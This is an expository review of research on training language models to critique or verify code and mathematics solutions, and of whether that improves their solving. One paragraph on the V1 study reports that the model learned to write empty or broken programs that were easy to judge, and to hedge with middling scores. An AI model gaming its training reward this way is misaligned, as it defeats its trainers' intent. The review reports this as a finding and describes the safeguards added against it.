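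The training set had 23,069 programming problems. For the main model, the researchers turned a random 20% of them into critique items. In these, the model reads a problem and a program, decides whether the program is correct, and earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict. The other 80% remained solving items, where the model writes a program and earns a reward equal to the share of test cases the program passes. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on solving items only. Both models saw the same problems, so the critique items replaced some of the main model's practice at solving.

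Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote the programs to be judged. It is much larger than the models being trained but does not reason at length, and it solved 32.2% of the problems, compared with 43.7% for Qwen3-4B. Unlike the CFT models, Critique-Coder therefore did not learn from a stronger teacher.

The labels were imperfect, so the model must sometimes have received a reward for approving faulty code. Some correct programs ran too slowly to finish every test in time, so Ruan and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that passes 25 of 30 tests is therefore labelled correct even if a real bug caused the 5 failures. They had also discarded test cases longer than 200 tokens to save time, which probably removed many of the large inputs that expose inefficient programs.

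The table gives the percentage correct on each test. EvalPlus has short Python functions, BigCodeBench has tasks that use software libraries, Aider-Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages, and LiveCodeBench has competition problems.

| Test | 4B: untrained | 4B: solving only | 4B: 20% critique | 8B: untrained | 8B: solving only | 8B: 20% critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 85.2 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
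| BigCodeBench, full | 42.0 | 40.6 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 20.9 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 21.8 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| **Average** | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

("Untrained" here means before this round of training.)

The mixed models beat the solving-only models by 1.5 and 1.7 points on average. The differences are small, and Ruan and colleagues report no repeated training runs. But the mixed models did at least as well on every test at both sizes, which would be unlikely if critique items made no difference.

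LiveCodeBench v5 is the weakest evidence in the table, because the researchers also used it to choose which saved version of a model to report. Leaving it out changes the result little. On the other four tests, the mixed model leads the model trained only on solving by 1.2 points at 4B and 1.9 at 8B.

Solving-only training was a weak baseline. It raised the 4B model's average by less than a point and lowered its scores on EvalPlus and the full BigCodeBench. One possible reason is the reward for partly correct programs. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed does not reliably work better than rewarding only programs that pass every test. Partly correct programs can produce conflicting updates that partly cancel out. Critique items are rewarded simply as right or wrong, which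 might account for some of their benefit. However, Li and colleagues did not find pass-rate rewards reliably worse either, so the difference in rewards probably does not explain all of critique training's lead.

The researchers also multiplied the reward for critique items by 0.8 to try to keep those items from dominating the first phase of training. Under the standard GRPO formula this has no effect, because the mean and standard deviation of the rewards shrink by the same factor. It could matter only if their version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation.

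#### Logic puzzles

Ruan and colleagues also tested the 4B models on four non-programming tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the reasoning benchmark used in the one-problem CFT experiments.

| Task | Untrained | Solving only | 20% critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with dates and times | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Ambiguous references | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Zebra puzzles (working out who owns what from clues) | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
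| Reasoning from a board game's rules | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| **Average** | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The mixed model beat the solving-only model by 4.0 points on these puzzles, compared with 1.5 on code. The critique items therefore seem to have improved a more general skill than programming. Checking a program means following its rules exactly through many steps, and the puzzles require similar care. The mixed model also reasoned for longer than the solving-only model on LiveCodeBench and put more comments in its code. Ruan and colleagues took the longer reasoning as a sign of more reflection. They didn't repeat the puzzle test with the 8B models.

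#### Changing the share of critique items

Ruan and colleagues tested whether using more than 20% critique data would help the 4B model further, keeping the total amount of training data the same.

| Share of critique items | Average | LiveCodeBench v5 | BigCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8 | 54.2 | 20.9 |
| 0% | 45.7 | 56.6 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.3 |
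| 100% | 44.5 | 56.6 | 17.6 |

Training only on critiques left the model slightly worse than before. The researchers suggested that such a model leans toward judging and gets worse at producing the long solutions that harder tests require. They concluded that critique training should supplement training on solving, not replace it.

The average makes the result look worse than it is. Almost the whole drop comes from the hard part of BigCodeBench, which has only 148 problems, so the fall from 20.9 to 17.6 amounts to five problems. Those 148 problems are also in the full BigCodeBench, so the average counts them twice. Without the column for the hard part, the critique-only model averages 51.2, the untrained model 50.8 and the solving-only model 51.4. On LiveCodeBench, the critique-only model scored as high as the solving-only one. Training on critiques alone probably did little for programming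 overall, though there is some sign that it hurt performance on harder tasks. The test covered only four mixtures, so the best share could be well above or below 20%.

### Self-verification in mathematics

The second study reached a more favorable conclusion about rewarding verdicts alone. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge their own solutions to mathematics problems, with no reward for solving the problems. They used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at such length as Qwen3 does in thinking mode.

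Each training step worked as follows:

1. The current model wrote 8 solutions to each of 128 problems, or 1,024 in total.
2. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers and labelled each solution correct or incorrect.
3. The software discarded malformed and overlong solutions, along with any problem that the model had failed all 8 times. From the rest it chose 128 solutions to a wide range of problems, half of them correct and half incorrect.
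4. The model judged each chosen solution 8 times, and GRPO rewarded the correct verdicts.

Researchers call such data on-policy, meaning it comes from the current version of the model. As the model changes during training, the solutions it has to judge change too.

Equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions matter because a model's own attempts are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. Without balancing, the model could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict.

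Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on solving, using the same problems and 1,000 training steps for both. They then tested both kinds of model only on solving, using six sets of mathematics problems and averaging over 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Solving only: accuracy | Verdicts only: accuracy | Solving only: tokens per answer | Verdicts only: tokens per answer |
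|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

On average, models trained on verdicts, with no reward for solving problems, did about as well as models trained only to solve them. Some differences on individual benchmarks were larger. The 7B model trained on verdicts scored higher than the one trained to solve problems on MATH-500 (74.7 against 70.9), but lower on the AMC23 competition (59.7 against 65.3) and on AIME25 (11.7 against 18.1).

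The verdict-trained models also wrote much shorter answers, using about a quarter of the tokens at 7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models being better at detecting errors, so that they check their work when it is useful and skip the needless checking that lengthens other models' answers. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked models to continue them. The verdict-trained model recovered more often than either the untrained model or the solving-only one. This supports the claim about detecting errors, but it doesn't show that better detection makes ordinary answers shorter.

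#### The missing starting scores

The main comparison does not include the untrained models, so it can't show how much either method improved them. Two methods can get the same score because both worked well or because neither had much effect.

The paper gives comparable starting scores only for the 1.5B model under majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem 32 times and submits its most frequent answer. On four of the tests, these scores average 23.1 before training, 23.4 after 1,000 steps of training on solving, and 25.1 after training on verdicts.

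Majority voting can hide progress, because a model may give the right answer more often without changing which answer is most frequent. These figures therefore do not rule out improvement in single attempts, and Chen and colleagues' training curves show the 1.5B model's accuracy rising as it learns to verify. The paper does not report how well the 3B and 7B models solved problems before training. Its evidence supports the claim that training on verdicts matched training on solving in this experiment, but gives much less support to the claim that verdicts alone produce a large improvement.

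Verdict training also uses more computation per step in this comparison. In each step, the model writes 1,024 solutions and then 1,024 verdicts, while solving-only training stops after the solutions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that self-verification adds computation. The shorter answers would offset part of it.

#### Combining verdicts with solving

Because the two kinds of training produced such different answers, Chen and colleagues expected them to complement each other. They compared three ways to combine them:

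- **Mixed:** each training step rewards both solving and verdicts, following a method from earlier research.
- **Verdicts first:** the model trains on verdicts for 400 steps and then on solving for 600.
- **Alternating:** the model trains on solving for a number of steps, then judges the solutions it has just written, and repeats the cycle.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
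| Verdicts only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verdicts first | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

The alternating schedule beat solving-only training at every size, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points, which is the study's strongest result for anyone who wants the best solver. But at 3B it did no better than training on verdicts alone. Training on verdicts first and then on solving for 600 steps gave almost the same scores as verdicts alone at all three sizes.

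Mixing the two rewards in the same step worked worst of the three combinations, and at 7B it did worse than solving alone. Critique-Coder also mixes solving and critique items in the same batch, but it gained from the mixture. So the order of training can't be the only thing that matters, though the two mixtures differed in too many other ways to compare directly.

### Why verdicts alone worked better in one study

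The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ruan and colleagues' model, trained only on verdicts, scored 1.2 points below its solving-only counterpart, mostly because of a few hard problems. Chen and colleagues' models scored between 0.5 points below and 1.5 points above solving-only models, which may not have improved much themselves. Some difference remains to be explained, and the experiments differed in many ways.

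| | Critique-Coder, 100% critique | Self-verification study |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the solutions | Another, weaker model, before training began | The model itself, throughout training |
| Subject | Programming | Mathematics |
| Models | Qwen3 in thinking mode | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
| Correct and incorrect solutions | No balancing described; about a third of the solutions passed | Equal numbers |
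| Basis for the label | More than 80% of tests passed | Final answer matches the reference |
| Length of training | One pass, or about 180 steps | 1,000 steps |

Neither team varied these conditions one at a time. Other experiments bear on some of them.

#### Own solutions or another model's

A model that judges its own work practises on the kinds of mistakes it makes. Learning to spot these mistakes might help the model avoid them, while learning to spot another model's might not. The source of the solutions made little difference in critique fine-tuning, but in that method a teacher had explained what was wrong with each solution.

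In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, scoring each from 1 to 10. In one version, the model compared programs it had just written, and in another, programs that the untrained model had written beforehand. Training on fresh programs gave better results on all three coding tests. However, the researchers measured this after the model had generated several candidates and chosen the best, so the improvement may have come from better judging rather than better programming.

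Singh and colleagues' main experiment supports Ruan and colleagues' finding that judging helps when combined with solving. Both methods used 8 outputs per problem. The combined method used 4 for solving and 4 for judging, while the baseline used all 8 for solving. Without any selection among candidates, the combined model scored 2.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 higher on v6 and 8.7 higher on CodeContests, another set of competition problems. They used a separate set of problems to choose between saved versions of the model, which avoids Critique-Coder's difficulty with LiveCodeBench. Judging one program at a time worked less well than comparing two, by about 6 points on CodeContests. They did not train a model on judging alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging is enough by itself.

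Training a model on its own solutions also creates new ways for it to earn rewards without improving. Singh and colleagues found that if the model practised on pairs of incorrect programs, it could start writing empty or obviously broken ones, because these were easy to judge. They therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program. They also gave no reward for scores in the middle of the scale, because the model had learned to hedge by giving every program a middling score. Chen and colleagues' rules offer similar protection by dropping problems with no correct solution and requiring half of the chosen solutions to be correct. Critique-Coder didn't need this kind of safeguard, because its programs came from another model and could not get worse during training.

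#### Code or mathematics

A model can often judge a mathematics solution by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers. When it does, a reward for correct verdicts also rewards correct solving. Chen and colleagues do not make clear whether the model saw the full working or only the final answer. If it saw only the answer, it would have had little choice but to solve the problem itself.

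This shortcut works less well for code. Two correct programs can look completely different, so writing a second one does not show whether the first is correct. The model has to trace what the program does, which is useful practice but less like writing a program. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and left the question of other subjects open.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check code without rewarding it for solving problems. The model writes test cases instead of verdicts. Each test gives an input and the output a correct program should produce. At first, the model earns a reward if a known correct solution passes the test. Later, a particular faulty program must also fail it. Such a test is a concrete criticism of the program, because anyone can run it and see the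 failure.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved in a single attempt on TACO, a set of programming problems, and on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | TACO | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.63 | 14.38 |
| Writing tests only | 7.85 | 15.95 |
| Solving only | 11.16 | 18.53 |
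| Both | 12.31 | 20.63 |

Training only on tests improved the model's own programs about 40% as much as training on solving did, and combining the two worked best. These results suggest that checking code can improve a solver even without a reward for solving, so the subject being code does not by itself explain Critique-Coder's result. They also suggest that checking is a poor substitute for practice at writing code, which fits Ruan and colleagues' advice to combine them. The comparison is still indirect, since predicting a program's correct output demands more than giving a one-word verdict.

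*ExecuCritic*, another 2026 system for code, is less helpful on this question. Its coder and critic share a frozen base model, but each has its own small set of trainable parameters. Training the critic therefore can't directly change the coder, which could benefit only through the critic's feedback.

#### Thinking models, label balance and training time

Qwen3 already does a good deal of checking in thinking mode, so training on verdicts may have added less than it did for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Xu and colleagues' model also reasoned at length and still improved from learning to write tests, but it started out much weaker than Qwen3-4B and so had more room to improve.

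Label balance could matter under GRPO. Only about a third of the programs in Critique-Coder's training data passed, so a model that called every program wrong would be right most of the time. Once it gave the same verdict in all 8 outputs for a program, that program would provide no further training signal. Chen and colleagues' balanced batches reduce the reward for calling every program wrong. Their training also lasted more than five times as many steps, which gave any benefit from verdicts more time to appear. Neither study includes a run that would separate the effect of label balance from that of training length.

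## Does the gain come from critiquing?

Models often solve problems better after learning to criticise solutions, but criticism may not be what helps them. A teacher's critique usually contains correct working as well as a verdict, and almost any further training can change how a base model answers questions. Four explanations are plausible:

- The model learns to spot mistakes, then uses that skill while solving problems.
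- The critiques contain the teacher's solutions, so the model is still learning from correct answers.
- The training brings out ability that the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation.
- Critique training looks good because researchers compared it with poor imitation training.

More than one of these explanations may be right. A poor comparison could explain why critique training beats imitation, but not why a model scores higher than it did before training.

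### Spotting mistakes while solving

If critique training teaches error-checking, a trained model should be better at noticing that a solution in progress has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by having models continue partly finished solutions containing inserted mistakes. On 1,545 problems from several benchmarks, the model trained on verdicts recovered much more often than the untrained model, and the model trained on solving did only slightly better than the untrained one. This is the most direct evidence that verdict training changes how a model works on a problem, as well as how it judges finished solutions.

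Chen and colleagues also had their models judge solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training on verdicts made the 1.5B model 16 points better at judging than training on solving did, but made the 7B model less than a point better. The advantage in solving problems shrank in the same order across the three models, from 1.5 points at 1.5B to slightly below zero at 7B. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the pattern one would expect if better judging led to better solving.

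#### A critique direction inside the model

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for error-checking inside models that had received no special critique training. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can record the activations in two situations and subtract one set from the other. The difference is a direction, which they can later add to the model's activations to see how its behavior changes.

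The team used Qwen3-4B and three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They found the direction as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote the start of a line of reasoning for each problem, containing an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. The model had to continue from it.
2. The researchers compared the conclusion of the model's reasoning with its final answer. With the R1 models, 55 to 78% of the altered GSM8K word problems ended with a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but a correct final answer. The models had apparently corrected the mistake without saying so.
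3. For 1,000 problems, the researchers paired a run of this kind with an ordinary run, in which both the reasoning and the answer were correct.
4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each final answer and took the mean difference between the paired runs.

For layer *ℓ* and *N* problems, the direction is

*v*_ℓ = (1/*N*) Σ_q [*h*_ℓ(*q*, with mistake) − *h*_ℓ(*q*, ordinary)],

where *h*_ℓ is the average activation. To steer the model, the researchers replaced each activation *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the direction and a negative one weakens it. The words most closely associated with the direction included "Wait", "however", "Nope" and "wrongly".

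Both runs in a pair end with the correct answer, so the direction does more than separate right answers from wrong ones. Phan and colleagues also found different activations in runs that recovered from a mistake and runs that did not, which suggests that the direction doesn't only mark that the model has read a mistake.

Steering had a large effect on problems with inserted mistakes. Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the altered GSM8K problems without steering, nearly 90% with *α* = 1, and slightly more than half with *α* = −1. Positive steering also raised the models' scores by about 5 points on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a written solution.

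The effect on ordinary problems was much smaller. Across four models and four benchmarks, positive steering raised 7 of the 16 scores, left 7 unchanged and lowered 2, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Negative steering lowered scores by nearly 3 points on average. One of the larger gains, Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7 to 62.9 on GSM8K, is hard to interpret because elsewhere in the paper the same model answers 96% of GSM8K correctly without steering.

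A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to recover from than inserted ones. On unaltered GSM8K problems, when a model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5 to 11% of the time. Any of these models can detect an error like 3 + 4 = 6, but their own mistakes tend to be ones they can't recognize. Tests with inserted mistakes, including Chen and colleagues', therefore probably overstate how much error-checking helps with ordinary problems.

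Phan and colleagues' experiments show that a model's internal error detection can affect its answers. They did not measure whether critique training strengthens it.

#### A poor critic of its own answers

The critique fine-tuning (CFT) experiments provide some evidence against the error-checking explanation. If CFT worked by teaching a model to find mistakes, the model should be good at reviewing its own finished answers (post-hoc self-critique). Wang and colleagues had their CFT model solve a problem, judge the answer and try again if it found a fault, up to eight times. At a temperature of 0.1, this lowered its score on MATH from 78.8 to 77.9. Writing the solution and the critique together in one response lowered it to 77.2.

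In one example, Chandra has four bowls of different colors and four glasses in the same colors. The question is how many ways she can pair a bowl with a glass, and the answer is 4 × 4 = 16. In one attempt, the model assumed that the colors had to match, answered 1 and approved its answer. In another, it answered 16, then rejected that answer.

It seems unlikely that skill at critiquing produced most of CFT's 19-point average gain, because CFT trains the model to judge finished solutions and the model still critiques its own unreliably. It could nonetheless have become better at checking its steps while it works. Error-checking is a better-supported explanation for the smaller gains from reinforcement learning on verdicts.

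### Learning from the teacher's solutions

The student may learn to solve problems from the correct working inside the critiques, because a teacher that finds a mistake often corrects it too. In Wang and colleagues' one-problem experiment, the teachers had to correct mistakes. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o only had to explain briefly whether an answer was right, but explaining an error often means redoing the step.

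The 5-point drop with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation. But a weaker teacher also makes more mistakes when it judges solutions, so we would expect the drop even if the student learned only from the judgments.

Training on GPT-4o's own answers did worse than training on critiques from either teacher. If critiques worked by passing on solutions, complete solutions from the same teacher should have worked at least as well. The one-problem experiment is even harder to reconcile with this explanation, because training on 600 correct solutions by the same seven teachers made every model worse. The critiques' benefit can't have come from showing the models how to solve that problem, which was to calculate the wind speed on a sail.

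Reinforcement learning on verdicts uses no teacher, so its gains show that critique training can help without a teacher's solutions. But Critique-Coder's advantage over practice at solving problems was less than 2 points. The gains from CFT were much larger, and a good deal of them may come from the teacher.

#### Reading critiques instead of writing them

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' method, critique-guided distillation, separates the information in a critique from the act of writing one. For a problem *x*, the student's own solution *y*, a teacher's critique *c* and the teacher's improved answer *ŷ*, training maximises

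log *P*(*ŷ* | *x*, *y*, *c*; *θ*),

where *c* is now part of the input. In the test the student sees only the problem, as in CFT.

The table shows each method's average score on five mathematics tests. The students in each row trained on the same questions, except that the Qwen result for critique-guided distillation and CFT comes from a separate comparison with a shared teacher.

| Student | Untrained | Teacher's answers | CFT | Critique-guided distillation |
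|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 26.2 | – | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | – | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | – | 42.2 | 49.0 |

(The paper gives the untrained S1.1-3B an average of 35.4, but its five scores average 39.7. The tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include AIME24 in place of GSM8K.)

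All five students did better with critique-guided distillation, in which they read critiques and wrote answers, than with CFT, in which they wrote critiques. CFT left S1.1-3B, a small reasoning model, slightly below its starting score. If writing critiques were the main source of the gain, CFT should have done better. But critique-guided distillation also gives the student improved answers, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the critiques.

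Another of their experiments used about 10,000 problems and changed only the critique, keeping the student's solutions and the target answers fixed. They trained three models for each version and averaged the results.

| Critique in the input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the student's actual mistake | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
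| Taken from an unrelated problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques worked best, even though the student was trained to imitate the same answers in every case. They beat a generic sentence by 1.5 points on MATH-500. The differences were larger on two other tests, but those have only 40 and 30 problems. The student therefore seems to learn something from an explanation of what went wrong that it doesn't learn from the correct answer, but the effect is much smaller than CFT's gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

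### Bringing out existing ability

A model can't learn algebra, geometry and number theory from one problem about wind on a sail, so most of the mathematics behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 14.9-point gain must already have been in the model. Llama's smaller gain of 4.2 points fits this explanation.

In Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' experiments, the gain from CFT varied even more between models. CFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 14.4 points but changed the other four students' scores by between −0.8 and +2.0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only one of the five without earlier instruction training, and this may matter as much as the mathematics in its pretraining. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model from another company, gained 7 points in the original CFT experiments.

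#### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, discusses an experiment in which Shao and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

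Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, even though they gave the model no information about which answers were right. A wrong answer was as likely to earn a reward as a right one, so every output had an expected advantage of zero.

The table compares these results with other ways of training the same model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500 |
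|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, correct rewards | 29.1 |
| CFT, 50,000 critiques | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, random rewards | 21.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one problem | 20.6 |
| CFT, one problem | 17.8 |

Training on 50,000 critiques raises the score only slightly more than training with random rewards, and training on 600 critiques raises it less than random rewards do. For this model and this test, a gain of about 20 points is therefore weak evidence that a training method teaches mathematics.

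Wang and colleagues report that the gains from random rewards did not carry over to Llama or to OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. Later work suggests that the effect depends on more than the model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a math problem. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two versions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that the instruction prompts some useful behavior, which random updates can then reinforce.

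*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the clipping rule in algorithms such as GRPO. Under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's word choices are. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. Under any of these explanations, a model could improve without learning new mathematics.

#### Starting scores and familiar questions

The gains in the table start from different baselines because papers report different scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. On MATH-500, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report 55.4, while the one-problem CFT paper reports both 52.6 and 58.6. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), which criticised conclusions drawn from single runs and small tests, reports 64.3. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by almost 12 points, although the model is the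 same.

Under Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, the average gain from one-problem CFT falls to 10.0 points, almost two-fifths of which comes from Minerva-Math. On AIME24, the trained model scores 18.8, below the untrained model's 20.7. A base model can score badly because it rambles or fails to give its answer in the expected form, and brief training may fix that without improving its mathematics.

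The model may also have seen some of the test questions before, a problem called contamination. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first part of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found almost no overlap between their training questions and their tests, but that check can't detect questions the model saw in pretraining.

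Contamination does not explain all of CFT's gain. AIME25 and the logic puzzles in BIG-Bench Extra Hard date from 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, so the model can't have been recalling these questions. One-problem CFT raised the model's score on AIME25 from 10.8 to 14.6, while imitation lowered it to 6.7. Training on critiques of a single problem about cause and effect raised its average on three kinds of puzzle from 10.5 to 25.2, while imitation raised it to 13.7. Because the starting scores were low, some of these gains could come from improvements in the form of the answers.

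Elicitation is the best explanation for the size of CFT's gains on Qwen models, but it doesn't explain why training on critiques brings out more ability than training on solutions. Training on correct solutions to the sail problem should also have elicited the model's existing mathematical ability, yet it lowered the model's scores.

### How good was the imitation training?

In the CFT experiments, models trained by imitation often scored no higher than they had before training, sometimes even when GPT-4o had written the answers. Developers routinely use imitation to improve models, so this result may mean that the training was too short or used the wrong kind of text.

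Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models to imitate long mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-32B, keeping only examples with correct answers. After one pass through about 20,000 examples, Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics but had improved little in some other subjects and become worse in others. After eight passes, many of these scores had risen above their starting point. Researchers who tested the model only partway through training could have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise.

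Repetition helped even when the number of updates was the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 61.7 on AIME24, compared with 48.0 for one pass through 20,000. Wang and colleagues' main CFT experiments used one pass and about 100 updates, so longer training might have improved their imitation models. But GPT-4o's answers are shorter and easier to learn than the reasoning in Ren and colleagues' experiments, so extra passes might have helped less.

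The kind of text made a larger difference. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Text to imitate | MATH-500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B's final solutions, without its reasoning | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B's reasoning and solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| Reasoning about a number game | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 |

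The number game is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. It involves only simple arithmetic, but the reasoning contains many failed attempts, checks and changes of plan. Imitating this reasoning helped far more than imitating finished solutions to real mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned these habits and used them elsewhere.

This result suggests how the error-checking and weak-baseline explanations could both be right. A critique restates the rule, tests each step and sometimes substitutes the answer back into the problem. An ordinary answer from GPT-4o does much less of this. CFT may have worked because its text contained checking, and imitation might work just as well if the solutions contained checking too. This probably depends on the model, since reasoning about Countdown raised InternLM2.5-20B's score on MATH-500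 by less than a point.

#### Six hundred answers to one question

The one-problem experiment has another weakness as a test of imitation, because all 600 of the imitation model's training examples had the same question as input. The CFT model was also trained on only one question, but with 100 different solutions to critique, so it had to use its input to produce the right critique.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) showed how imitation training can suffer when part of the input never changes. The researchers trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king always counted as 10, and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with fixed names for the moves. When new instructions changed the card values or the names, the models mostly ignored them. The researchers then gave models the new instructions but marked their answers by the old rules,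 and in most cases the success rate was almost back to normal. The models could still play, but they had learned to ignore the instructions that stayed the same throughout training.

Varying the instructions during training largely solved this problem. With worked reasoning added, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two games. That reasoning came from a model that had learned the games by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. It does suggest that 600 answers to a single question are an unusually poor set of examples. But varied questions alone would not have made imitation effective in Wang and colleagues' study, because training on 40,900 problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average by only 1.6 points.

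Poor settings can hurt CFT too. In Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' experiments, raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.000001 to 0.000005 lowered CFT's average from 39.3 to 30.1. That drop is larger than CFT's original 6.7-point lead over imitation of GPT-4o's answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang and colleagues had used the higher rate, but with batches eight times as large. Neither group's comparison is enough to establish which method is better without tuning each one separately.

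### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would have one teacher write five kinds of training text about the same questions and the same attempted solutions:

| Training text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Short answers | The usual imitation baseline |
| Long answers in which the teacher checks its own steps | Whether imitation catches up when the text includes checking |
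| Critiques with corrections | Ordinary CFT |
| Critiques that identify the mistake but give no corrected working or answer | Whether the model needs the teacher's solutions |
| Critiques that belong to other problems | Whether the criticism has to be relevant |

If the model learns mainly from the teacher's solutions, removing the corrections should remove most of the gain. If it learns to check for errors, critiques without corrections should still work, mismatched critiques should fail, and the trained model should recover more often from mistakes it makes naturally. If critique training elicits ability the model already has, even mismatched critiques should help, but mainly in models with a lot of unused ability. If the gain comes from comparing against a weak imitation baseline, training on long answers that include checking should work as well as training on critiques.

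Each kind of text should contain the same total number of tokens. Researchers should choose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each, using problems that don't appear in the final tests. The tests should be newer than the models, and the untrained models should get prompts that let them show what they can do. The models should include base versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could search it for the test questions.

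This would take relatively little compute. Trying four learning rates for each text and model, then repeating the best one twice, would take 90 training runs. At 8 processor hours each, as in the original CFT experiments, that is 720 hours, less than SimpleRL needed to train one model. Generating the teacher's text and running any extra passes would add to this total.

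## Is critic research safety work or capabilities work?

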